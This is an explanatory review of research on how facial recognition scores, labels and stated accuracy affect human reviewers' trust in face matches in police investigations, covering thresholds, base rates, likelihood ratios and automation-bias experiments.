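# How scores and explanations affect trust in facial recognition matches in criminal identification

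## What a face match shows and how much trust it warrants

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces to identify people. In a criminal investigation, police usually have a picture of an unknown person and a database of known people. The software proposes candidates from the database, and a human decides whether any of them is the person in the picture. That decision depends on the software's accuracy and on how people interpret what it displays, such as a rank, a score, and sometimes an image or a sentence meant to justify the result. Researchers in psychology, computer science and law have studied whether this information makes people trust a match more or less than its accuracy warrants.

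In a typical search, an officer crops a face from a shop's security camera still and submits it as the probe image, the photograph of the unknown person. The software compares it with a gallery, a database of known faces such as police booking photographs, and returns a candidate list, ranked from most to least similar. A search without a minimum score returns such a list even when the gallery does not contain the person. Michael King, a biometrics researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, searched for his own face in a set of booking photographs that did not include him (King, 2023). He got ten candidates, with scores from 0.374 down to 0.329 on a scale where a likely match scores above 0.7. Without the scores, the ranking would not have shown that all ten were unlikely matches.

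### From a photograph to a score

The software finds the face in the picture and rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then turns it into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that turn an image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. These numbers work like coordinates, giving each face a position in a space of 512 dimensions.

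Training determines the numbers a network uses to represent each face. Developers feed the network pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of them, so that two pictures of one person score higher and pictures of two people score lower, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). Nobody decides what any single number in a face's representation should stand for. SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison* (2022), from a working group of forensic specialists, warns that the patterns an algorithm uses do not correspond one to one with the eyes, nose or mouth.

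The similarity score measures how close two vectors lie. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vendors may rescale it, and some systems instead report a distance, where a lower number means a closer resemblance. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean different things in different products.

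An operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm used in the UK's Police National Database by searching good-quality photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 images. Those images included the volunteer's reference photograph in some searches but not in others.

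| Threshold | Person in gallery: search returns them | Person not in gallery: search returns someone anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The right-hand column is measured per search, whereas a false match rate is measured per comparison, and the two can differ greatly. A one-to-one check, such as at a passport gate, has only one chance of producing a false match, while a gallery search has one for every face enrolled. If the false match rate is f and the comparisons are independent, a search of N strangers produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of a million, that probability is more than 99.99%.

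Many police searches apply no threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". In an investigation, the software only sorts the gallery, and the reviewer decides whether there is a match. A reviewer is anyone who checks a proposed match, with or without training.

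### What accompanies a match, and who sees it

A match may be only a decision, "same" or "different", or it may come with a score, a rank, a saliency map (a heatmap of the parts of the face that most affected the result) or a written reason. All of these additions count here as explanations, because each justifies or qualifies the match. Scores come in many forms. An affidavit written by a technical expert for defence lawyers and published by the NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, lists percentages such as "Match 96.03%", whole numbers such as 535 with no stated maximum, and star ratings. Some agencies hide the score.

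Few people see the whole output of a search. In the UK, a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Elsewhere the reviewer may be a facial examiner (a specialist trained to compare faces feature by feature) or a detective who ran the search alone. New York's system returns 200 or more candidates, according to the affidavit, and one police department charged a suspect whom its software had ranked 319th. A detective who receives only the chosen name cannot know that the algorithm ranked 318 other people as more similar to the probe. Defendants and jurors may not learn this either, because prosecutors rarely disclose other candidates with equal or higher scores, according to *The two secrets of facial recognition technology* in the Daily Journal,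 a newspaper for lawyers.

An eyewitness normally sees no score, but the search still affects which faces the witness sees. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, had 104 students study a person's face and then pick that person out of six photographs shown one at a time. In most lineups the person was absent, and the top-ranked stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images appeared instead. Participants picked that stranger in 8% of lineups with the smallest gallery, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. A bigger gallery contains closer lookalikes, and the average similarity between culprit and stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.41. The study used only eight culprits, so the rates could differ with other faces. But it does mean that a witness who "confirms" a search result may be responding to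 the same resemblance that put the face at the top of the list.

### Why a score is not a probability

A score of "99%" measures how closely the faces in two photographs resemble each other. It can be misread as a 99% chance that the photographs show the same person, but resemblance alone cannot establish that chance.

Suppose a gallery holds one photograph each of a million people, and the threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Each search then puts about ten innocent people above the threshold. Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery half the time, and that the search finds him 95% of the time when he is there. An average search yields 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 culprits and 10 innocent people. Culprits therefore make up 0.475 / 10.475, or about 4.5%, of the faces above the threshold, even though the interface could print "99%" beside every face.

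A candidate's rank helps identify the culprit, since a true match usually scores higher than the strangers. But only 47.5% of these searches find the culprit, and nearly all of them return at least one candidate. Even if the culprit always ranked first when found, the top candidate would be the wrong person more than half the time.

Forensic scientists separate the strength of the evidence from the odds before it. They use the likelihood ratio, which *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* defines as the probability of the evidence if both images show the same person, divided by its probability if they show two different people:

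LR = P(E | same person) / P(E | different people)

Here the evidence E is a score above the threshold, and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.00001 = 95,000, which makes it strong evidence. But before the search, the odds that any particular face in the gallery belonged to the culprit were about 1 in 2 million. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.0475 to 1, which is the same 4.5% probability.

The same score can lead to very different probabilities of guilt, depending on the odds before the comparison. If the detective already had a suspect from other evidence, with an even chance of guilt, and compared only that person's photograph with the still, the same result would raise the probability to about 99.999%. If the detective searched a gallery instead, with everything else in the example held fixed, the probability would be 83% for a gallery of 10,000 people, 32% for 100,000, and less than 0.5% for 10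 million.

The invented false match rate is too high for good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists cites a NIST test in which the best algorithm searched 1.6 million booking photographs, using a booking photograph as the probe. It returned a false match in about one in 300 searches for people who were not in the gallery and missed about one in 2,000 people who were. If half the people sought are in the gallery, about 99.7% of its matches are correct. The probability that a match is correct can therefore range from under 5% to over 99%, and the display may look identical in either case.

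### Accuracy on the images police have

Most of the reassuring figures come from tests with cooperative subjects and decent cameras. Even a modest loss of image quality can cause many more missed matches. According to the Federation, the algorithm that did best on booking photographs missed about one match in 500 on those, but one in 30 when comparing kiosk pictures with visa photographs. Surveillance stills are often far worse, and there is no large collection of them with known identities to use for testing.

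For *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 artificial faces and drew galleries of 167 from them. They searched the galleries with probe images whose contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution they had altered step by step. About half the probes had a counterpart in the gallery. They used ArcFace, a widely used open-source model, at its recommended fixed threshold, and repeated the experiment 256 times. Misses increased as the images got worse, most steeply with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common near the original image quality and fell as the images got worse, because a blurred face looks less similar to every other face and so fewer strangers score above a fixed threshold. The highest miss rates were about twenty times the highest false positive rates, and error rates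 were generally worst for Black women.

Cuellar and colleagues' false positive curves contradict the statement, at the start of their discussion, that both kinds of error rise as images degrade. Their conclusion that facial recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even under the worst conditions also needs caution, because the comparison they tabulate uses error rates from high-quality photographs, and a gallery of 167 is unlikely to include many lookalikes. More usefully, they observe that false positives are most likely when the image looks ideal, which is when an investigator has least reason to doubt the result.

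Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) also found this asymmetry with real booking photographs in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. They set a threshold of 0.495 on good images, then reduced the probes to 14 by 14 pixels. At that threshold, the system rejected more than 98% of the probes of people who were in the gallery. The best threshold for the degraded images was around 0.32, but with thresholds tuned this way, only 66% to 84% of the accepted probes of enrolled people led to the right person. The degradation was simulated and all the faces were of Black men, so the figures will not apply exactly elsewhere. But a reviewer still cannot interpret a score of 0.4 without knowing the image quality, because that score is weak for a clear photograph and strong for a very poor one.

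A stricter threshold gives police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that when UK police chiefs raised the national database's threshold to reduce bias, the share of searches with potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change the following month after forces complained. Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. Because of the bias that the higher threshold was meant to reduce, the same score can warrant different levels of trust for different people. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found false positives in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, compared with 0.1% for white women.

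Scores can still be informative. In an experiment at Georgia State University, psychologists showed 237 people surveillance videos of six real crimes and asked them to identify each perpetrator from memory in a six-person lineup. They also used FaceNet, an older open-source system, to compare faces in the video frames with the same lineup photographs. Every suspect FaceNet picked at the highest level of similarity was guilty, and its accuracy fell as similarity decreased. Unclear video lowered its correct identifications from 43% to 39% and raised its false ones from 11% to 15%. FaceNet outperformed the participants, but it compared the images directly while they relied on memory.

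That is fair evidence that a higher score tends to go with a correct match, but it doesn't do much to support any particular cut-off. The many frames came from only six videos, and each face could be confused with only five others. A police search may compare a face with millions, and a score that no innocent person reaches in a lineup of six may be common among the top results from a national database.

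### Measuring reliance

People can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following the algorithm when it is wrong and one's own check should have caught the error, as when a detective accepts a candidate despite a plainly different ear shape. Under-reliance, or disuse, means overruling the algorithm when it is right, as when an examiner dismisses a true match because the man has since grown a beard. Calibrated reliance means following the algorithm to the extent that its accuracy in the case at hand warrants.

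Reviewers can't be expected to catch every false match, because some images show too little detail. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) tested people on faces of very low resolution. With ten pixels between the pupils, they were right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and with five pixels, 35.9%. Their average confidence was still 77% and 71%, respectively. A reviewer who endorses a false match on such an image has made an error that looking harder would not have prevented, so the remedy is to reject the image.

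Counting correct answers cannot separate a reviewer who sees more from one who merely says "same" more often. Signal detection theory does this with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and the false alarm rate F is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer also calls "same". The function z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then:

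- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer can tell whether two faces are the same or different, and a value of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The criterion measures how readily a reviewer answers "same". It is negative for reviewers who lean towards "same" and positive for those who lean towards "different".

A hypothetical reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of 0. When a high score appears beside every pair, the rates rise to 90% and 34%. Sensitivity is still about 1.7, but the criterion drops to about −0.4. The reviewer catches more true matches by accepting pairs more readily, without getting better at telling matches from non-matches.

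How much harm that shift does depends on how many of the proposed matches are true. Experiments often use equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, and in that case the shift lowers accuracy only from 80% to 78%. In the invented gallery search above, 1,000 candidates over the threshold would include about 45 culprits and 955 innocent people. With the original rates, the reviewer passes on 36 culprits and 191 innocent people. After the shift, the reviewer passes on about 41 culprits and 325 innocent people, an increase of five culprits and 134 innocent people.

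## Experiments that label a pair of faces "same" or "different"

An algorithm's decision is the simplest information a reviewer can see beside two faces. Psychologists have tested how it affects people's judgement by printing "same" or "different" next to pairs of photographs and asking people for their own answer. In the three main studies, the researchers assigned the labels themselves instead of using an algorithm, so they could put a wrong label on any pair.

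*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports such an experiment, run at the Maryland Test Facility, which evaluates biometric systems. The researchers gave 376 paid volunteers a paper booklet of face pairs. Two pairs showed celebrities, and 33 people who got those wrong were excluded, leaving 343. The researchers chose the other 12 pairs from a standard face-matching test and a US dataset of faces, using a commercial algorithm's scores to pick difficult ones. Half of these 12 showed the same person and half showed two different people.

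A control group of 120 saw the pairs on a grey background with no label. The researchers told another 103 volunteers that a computer had reviewed each pair, and told the remaining 120 that a person had. For these two groups, each page was either green with the words "same person" or orange with the words "different people". Each pair had one label in one version of the booklet and the other label in a second version, so the labels were right half the time, which the volunteers did not know.

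Volunteers rated each pair from −3 (absolutely certain these are different people) to +3 (absolutely certain this is the same person), with 0 for "not sure". The main analysis counted a rating of 1 or more as "same" and anything lower, including "not sure", as "different".

| Label shown | Correct answers | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
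|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 73% | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 75% | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the kinds of errors did. Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 25% of the time under a "same" label and 17% under a "different" label. They also recognised more true matches under a "same" label.

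The labels moved the average rating of a pair by only 0.39 of a step on the scale, and the change was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs. Howard and colleagues write that the labels shifted judgements by a full step, but that figure describes the movement of the criterion around the middle of the scale. In a post on Privacy SOS, two staff members of the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, cite the full step and conclude that police are more likely to believe a match even when their own eyes contradict it. The experiment did not involve police, and it doesn't show labels overriding what people plainly saw. Volunteers without labels wrongly accepted 19% of the different-person pairs, and the "same" label added about six percentage points, so most of the errors were due to the difficulty of the faces.

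### Whether people see less or say "same" more readily

Two years earlier, psychologists at the University of Kent had found a similar effect and suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. If so, people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell faces apart, should fall. Howard and colleagues found no clear fall. The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlapped in all three conditions, but those for the criterion, which measures readiness to say "same", did not overlap between the two labels. They repeated the analysis with stricter and looser definitions of a "same" answer, and overall discrimination again stayed almost constant. A small loss of sensitivity under the "same" label remains possible, but the evidence favours a change in readiness to say "same".

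The right remedy depends on how labels affect reviewers. A reviewer whose criterion has shifted may study the faces as carefully as before but require less resemblance to call them the same, so telling that reviewer to look harder may not help. If labels were instead distracting reviewers, a less conspicuous display or more viewing time might solve the problem.

The shift also makes the reviewer's agreement weaker evidence of a match. Without a label, volunteers said "same" for 70% of matching pairs and 19% of non-matching pairs, so they were about 3.7 times as likely to say it when the pair matched. With a "same" label, the figures were 72% and 25%, which lowered the ratio to about 2.9. A detective who treats the algorithm's decision and the reviewer's confirmation as independent therefore counts part of the algorithm's decision twice.

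Changing the criterion in response to a label can be reasonable. If the label comes from an accurate algorithm, a reviewer should give it some weight, especially when the faces are hard to judge. Howard and colleagues' labels deserved no weight, but the volunteers had no information about the labels' accuracy. The experiment shows that labels influence people, but not how people would treat a label whose reliability they knew.

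### Telling people to ignore or check the labels

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) report three experiments at Kent with 30 students each. The students compared 210 pairs of photographs, each pairing a student ID photo with a portrait taken under controlled conditions. Only 15 pairs showed different people, to imitate passport control, where impostors are rare. The labels on the pairs were right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the remaining 20%.

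In the first experiment, the researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore every label. The labels still affected accuracy. Students correctly identified 81% of same-person pairs when the label was right and 72% when it was wrong. For different-person pairs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61%. Accuracy on unresolved pairs was in between.

In the second experiment, the researchers told a new group of students that most labels were right but some were wrong, so they should check each pair carefully. For same-person pairs, accuracy fell from 85% with right labels to 66% with wrong ones. For different-person pairs, it fell from 70% to 48%, which means that despite the warning, the students accepted more than half of the pairs wrongly labelled "same".

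The third experiment built up students' trust in the labels by including no wrong ones in the first two-thirds of the trials. During the first third, students also learned after each answer whether they had been right. This resembles the experience of someone who has used a reliable system for a long time. In the final third, when wrong labels appeared, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on wrongly labelled same-person pairs than on correctly labelled ones, and 39 points lower for different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is uncertain because it depends on 30 answers, as each student saw only one wrongly labelled different-person pair.

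In the second experiment, the students also overruled the label on 15% of correctly labelled same-person pairs and 30% of correctly labelled different-person pairs, so they showed both over-reliance and under-reliance. Following every label would not have been a good strategy either, because labels that gave an answer were right only three times in four. The students were right about as often on unresolved pairs (74% of same-person pairs and 69% of different-person pairs).

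### Masks and stated accuracy

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) adapted the Maryland experiment to test what happens when people can see less of a face. In the first study, which had 150 participants, one group saw pairs in which one face had a digital grey mask over its lower part. Labels attributed to an algorithm were again right half the time.

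In the second study, with 497 participants, every labelled pair included a masked face. The researchers told one group that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and another that it was right 95% of the time. They asked a question about this figure before the task, excluded anyone who got it wrong, and printed the figure beside each pair as a reminder. Both figures were false, because the labels were still right only half the time.

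The table shows how often people called two different people "same" under each label. The last column gives the difference in criterion between the "different" and "same" labels, so a larger number means the labels had more influence.

| Faces and stated accuracy | False matches accepted, label "different" | False matches accepted, label "same" | Shift in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no figure | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
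| Mask, no figure | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Mask, "65%" | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Mask, "95%" | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

Masks more than doubled the labels' influence. They also reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, yet people's average confidence in their ratings did not change. People relied more on the labels when they could see less of the face, apparently without noticing. A blurred surveillance still might have the same effect, although Barragan and colleagues tested only masks. With masked faces, the labels may have affected sensitivity as well as the criterion. Sensitivity was 1.19 under a "different" label and 0.67 under a "same" label, but those estimates are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap.

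The criterion shifted less when the researchers stated an accuracy figure. Barragan and colleagues conclude that making reviewers aware of algorithm errors can reduce the bias that masks increase. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The group that saw masks without a figure took part in the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to see a figure or not. Only the group told "65%" had a significantly smaller criterion shift than that earlier group. The difference between the effects of "65%" and "95%" on people's ratings also fell just short of statistical significance.

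The results for false matches are more troubling. When the label was "same", people accepted 33% of false matches with no stated accuracy, 32% when told it was "95%" and 29% when told "65%". Stating the accuracy reduced the labels' influence mostly because people accepted more of the false matches that the label had correctly called "different". It offered little protection to an innocent person whom the algorithm had wrongly matched.

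Later experiments that based their labels on a real algorithm's scores are not much more encouraging. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that telling people the system's true accuracy did not significantly change how well they performed with its help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) truthfully told people that the system was right 92.3% of the time, but their accuracy still fell when it was wrong.

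### What people say they trust

Before the task, Howard and colleagues asked each group whether they trusted a computer, another person or themselves to identify someone. Of those asked about themselves, 73% said yes, compared with 56% for computers and 53% for other people. Computers and other people differed most clearly in distrust, as 8% said they did not trust a computer and 18% said they did not trust another person.

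The two sources had almost the same influence, despite volunteers' greater distrust of people. Changing the label from "different" to "same" increased acceptance of false matches by 8.7 percentage points when the label supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a person. For true matches, the increases were 5.8 and 5.2 points. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the volunteers who expressed distrust followed the labels as much as everyone else.

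Human opinions also influenced people in a task closer to reviewing security footage. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short CCTV-style videos, then asked whether a face matched the person they had just seen. Some videos came with a statement attributed to a super-recogniser, a person exceptionally good at recognising faces. When the face did match, a statement that it matched made participants more accurate and more confident. Better face recognition ability did not reduce the statements' influence, but only one participant scored at the level of a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about that group.

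In Barragan and colleagues' second study, stated trust fell during the task even though nobody learned which answers were correct. At the start, 69% of those who would see labels said they trusted an algorithm to identify a person. Afterwards, this fell to 53% among those told the algorithm was 95% accurate and 45% among those told it was 65% accurate. The difficulty of the task may explain part of the fall, because trust in human judgement also dropped in the control group, from 77% to 68%. After a dozen comparisons, participants' estimates of the algorithm's accuracy still generally matched the figure they had been given, although half the labels they had just seen were wrong.

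### Labels that do not follow an algorithm's errors

The main objection to all three label studies is that the researchers decided where the errors fell. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, point out that a real algorithm's errors are not random, since two different people it scores as similar are more likely to look alike to a human as well. Carragher and Hancock found that people tended to do worse on different-person pairs that a neural network scored as more similar, although the correlation was weak (−0.27). Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that none of their pairs produced an error in modern commercial algorithms. Their participants were therefore trying to catch mistakes that those algorithms would not have made.

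This could make the experiments underestimate the problem. With a real false match, the reviewer may see fewer differences that contradict the label, much as with a masked face. Reviewers may also trust a system that is nearly always right more than labels that are often wrong, as the third Kent experiment suggests. But when a system is that accurate, following it is usually the right decision, and a reviewer who resists it may discard more true matches than false ones. Studies have repeatedly found that labels influence judgments in the same direction, but the size of the effect in these experiments cannot be applied to a police search.

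*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) answers part of the objection by using real false matches from four commercial algorithms. Its 801 untrained reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that passed only a lenient threshold and 21% of those that passed a much stricter one. The false matches that remain at a stricter threshold are therefore harder for people to catch. The study left out the algorithms' decisions to avoid biasing the reviewers, so it is still unknown how many more of these false matches people would accept if they were labelled "same".

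## Accurate algorithms, and whether a score helps more than a bare decision

The labels that Howard and colleagues printed beside faces were arbitrary, so following them could not make anyone more accurate. Psychologists at the University of Stirling and the University of Adelaide have run a series of linked experiments in which the labels were mostly right. They compare the face-matching accuracy of people alone, people with an algorithm's help, and the algorithm alone.

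### Better with help, but worse than the algorithm alone

Carragher and Hancock recruited UK residents online for five experiments and gave them a test of 168 difficult face pairs, half of which matched. Everyone judged 84 pairs without help. For the other 84, some participants saw a line such as "Computer says: same", while a control group saw a message that the computer was offline. The researchers asked participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

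The labels came from a neural network developed at the University of Surrey. It classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers had to add errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed the labels on the pairs whose scores were closest to the network's threshold, where a real error would be most likely. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the computer displayed | Computer alone | People alone | People with the computer |
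|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Decision and score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Decision, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Decision, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Decision, wrong on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Decision, wrong on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Decision from a poor system, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
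| Decision from a poor system, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The accurate systems improved people's performance by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the control groups barely changed. But people always did worse than the accurate systems did alone. In the first experiment, people made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, and the computer made two. Even if they accepted both of the computer's errors, the other 12 or so must have come from overruling correct labels, although the researchers had truthfully told them that the computer would be right 97.6% of the time.

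People also missed the computer's errors. In the first experiment, a wrong label lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on matching pairs and 15 on non-matching ones, compared with judging the same pairs unaided. Those figures depend on only four pairs. Carragher and Hancock therefore designed their last experiment to give people the best chance of correcting the computer. In one version, the computer was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Participants could have beaten this system by correcting its obvious errors and accepting everything else. They scored 82.9%, while the system alone scored 90.5%, and a wrong label still lowered their accuracy on the easy pairs.

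The poor system's labels were barely better than chance, yet people's accuracy hardly changed, even among those told only that the system would be right on "most" pairs. This counts against the idea that people follow any label they see. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people may notice when a system is wrong about faces they find easy and then give its other labels less weight.

Signal detection theory gives a benchmark for how well a person and an algorithm could do together. If their errors are independent and the person weighs both sources of evidence perfectly, their combined sensitivity is:

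d′(together) = √(d′(person)² + d′(algorithm)²)

In the first experiment, sensitivity was 1.67 for people alone, 3.96 for the computer alone and 2.34 for people with the computer's help. The ideal combination would have reached about 4.3. People could not have achieved that, because the computer displayed only a decision and people tend to struggle with the same pairs as algorithms do, but less demanding strategies would also have done better than 2.34. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed all five experiments against a range of models of how people might combine their own judgement with a computer's. Performance was closest to the least efficient models tested. Bartlett and colleagues note that people use automated help just as inefficiently in visual search and numerical estimation, so the problem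 is not specific to faces.

### What a score near the threshold should tell a reviewer

A bare decision of "same" doesn't show whether the score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it, although errors are much more likely when it barely passed. A reviewer who sees the score could accept the clear cases and spend more time on the close ones.

The scores that Carragher and Hancock displayed show how much difference this could make. For correctly labelled pairs, they clustered around 0.77 when the faces matched and 0.23 when they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.09 in both cases. The threshold was 0.50. If the scores are normally distributed, a score of 0.51 is about twice as likely for a matching pair as for a non-matching one. A score of 0.55 is 28 times as likely, and a score of 0.60 nearly 800 times.

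A layperson's opinion is much weaker evidence than most of those scores. Without labels, Howard and colleagues' volunteers declined to say "same" for 81% of non-matching pairs and 30% of matching ones, so they were 2.7 times as likely to do so when the faces didn't match. If matches and non-matches are equally common, a reviewer's doubt should outweigh a score of 0.51, but not one of 0.55. Where matches are rare, as in a large search, higher scores need checking too. If one candidate in 20 is the right person, a score of 0.54 leaves a 43% chance of a match, although the display would show "same". These calculations assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the algorithm's, which is optimistic.

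The score brought no clear benefit in Carragher and Hancock's second experiment, which displayed lines such as "Computer says: 0.75 (same)". The two wrong labels had the scores closest to the threshold, 0.45 and 0.55, so people could have used the scores to identify the pairs that needed checking. People improved by about 10 percentage points with the score and 8 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

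One reason may be that a bare score does not tell people how fast the evidence changes as the score moves away from the threshold. Someone who sees 0.55 cannot know whether the odds are 28 to 1 or 2 to 1. People's own sense of difficulty may also compete with the score. Carragher and Hancock found that more than 90% of people correctly judged some pairs that scored close to the real network's threshold, while fewer than half correctly judged some pairs that scored far from it. The score may also have affected people in ways the experiment could not detect, because they could answer only "same" or "different".

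### Scores and bare decisions when mismatches are rare

Mueller and colleagues tested that possibility by asking people how confident they were. They also made the task more like checking passports. Only 16 of the 160 pairs of male faces showed two different people, and the ethnic mix of the faces followed London's census. A research algorithm from Imperial College London classified every pair correctly, and this time the researchers added no errors. They told participants, all London residents, that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been right more than 99.9% of the time on earlier pairs.

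Participants rated each pair from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same"), then saw it again with the algorithm's output and gave a second rating. One group of 54 saw a score between 0 and 1 and learned that 0.5 was the threshold. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The algorithm's real threshold was 0.3, so the researchers rescaled the scores to move it to 0.5, which turned a raw score of 0.65 into 0.75. They did not test whether rescaling made the scores easier to understand.

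The algorithm's help improved sensitivity substantially, and the two groups did almost equally well (p = 0.75 for the difference). Nobody got every pair right, although anyone who always followed the algorithm would have. People who saw bare decisions were more inclined to say "match" than the other group (p = 0.003 for the difference in criterion), so they missed more of the mismatches.

The scores also affected confidence. Mueller and colleagues divided each change in a rating by the largest change possible in that direction, so a move from 4 to 5 counted as half of the two steps available. In the group that saw scores, this measure rose with the algorithm's score (correlations of 0.68 for matching pairs and 0.63 for non-matching pairs). People moved further towards "definitely same" after a very high score than after one just above the threshold. In the group that saw only decisions, the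 correlations were −0.11 and 0.06, neither statistically significant. This group's confidence rose about as much when the score was near the threshold as when it was far from it, which made them overconfident about the pairs near the threshold.

The difference in criterion is harder to interpret because the groups took part in consecutive studies, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. The bare-decision group was also more inclined to say "match" in its first ratings, before seeing the algorithm's answer for that pair. Mueller and colleagues propose that people who see "match" nine times out of ten come to expect it, while seeing scores reminds people that some matches are less certain than others. Consistent with this, the bare-decision group already leaned towards "match" in the first 40 pairs, while the other group moved that way more gradually. But the results would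 look similar if people in the bare-decision group had been more inclined to say "match" before the study began.

In a follow-up experiment, another 111 Londoners judged the same pairs without hearing anything about an algorithm. Their criterion, or how readily they said "match", differed significantly from that of the group given scores, but not from that of the group given bare decisions. So bare decisions did not clearly make people more inclined to say "match" than no algorithm at all. It seems more likely that the large number of matching pairs created the bias towards "match" and the scores partly counteracted it. The comparison is imperfect because the 111 had already seen every pair once, when they rated how similar the faces looked.

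Those similarity ratings may help explain why people overrule an algorithm that they know is almost always right. The ratings correlated at about 0.9 with people's judgements of whether the faces matched, but at only 0.54 with the algorithm's scores for matching pairs and 0.43 for non-matching pairs. The 0.43 figure is uncertain because it comes from 16 pairs. People and the algorithm often differed about which faces were most alike, so the algorithm could correctly report a match between two faces that looked quite different to the person judging them.

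Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score. The confidence results support this, since a reviewer who forwards a match should be less certain of it when the algorithm's score was borderline. But the experiment cannot show whether scores help people catch an algorithm's errors, because the algorithm made none. The experiment also included nine matches for every mismatch, whereas almost everyone on a police candidate list is the wrong person.

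### Who uses the help well, and how trust changes

Some people benefit much more from an algorithm than others. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) tested whether trust explains the difference. In the main experiment, 160 people in the United States judged 40 face pairs alone and 40 with a system that was right on 38 of them. Before asking how much participants trusted the system, the researchers told them it was 95% accurate and showed them three examples of its answers, including one error. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, again below the system's own 95%.

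The 130 people who said before using the system that they trusted it to help them improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who said they did not. People who trusted the system more relative to themselves also tended to eliminate a larger share of their errors (rank correlation 0.32). General attitudes to artificial intelligence seem to matter less, since a questionnaire about trust in AI did not predict how much people followed the algorithm in Mueller and colleagues' study. Self-confidence is not a good basis for deciding when to overrule a system, because Carragher and colleagues found that it was not significantly related to people's accuracy.

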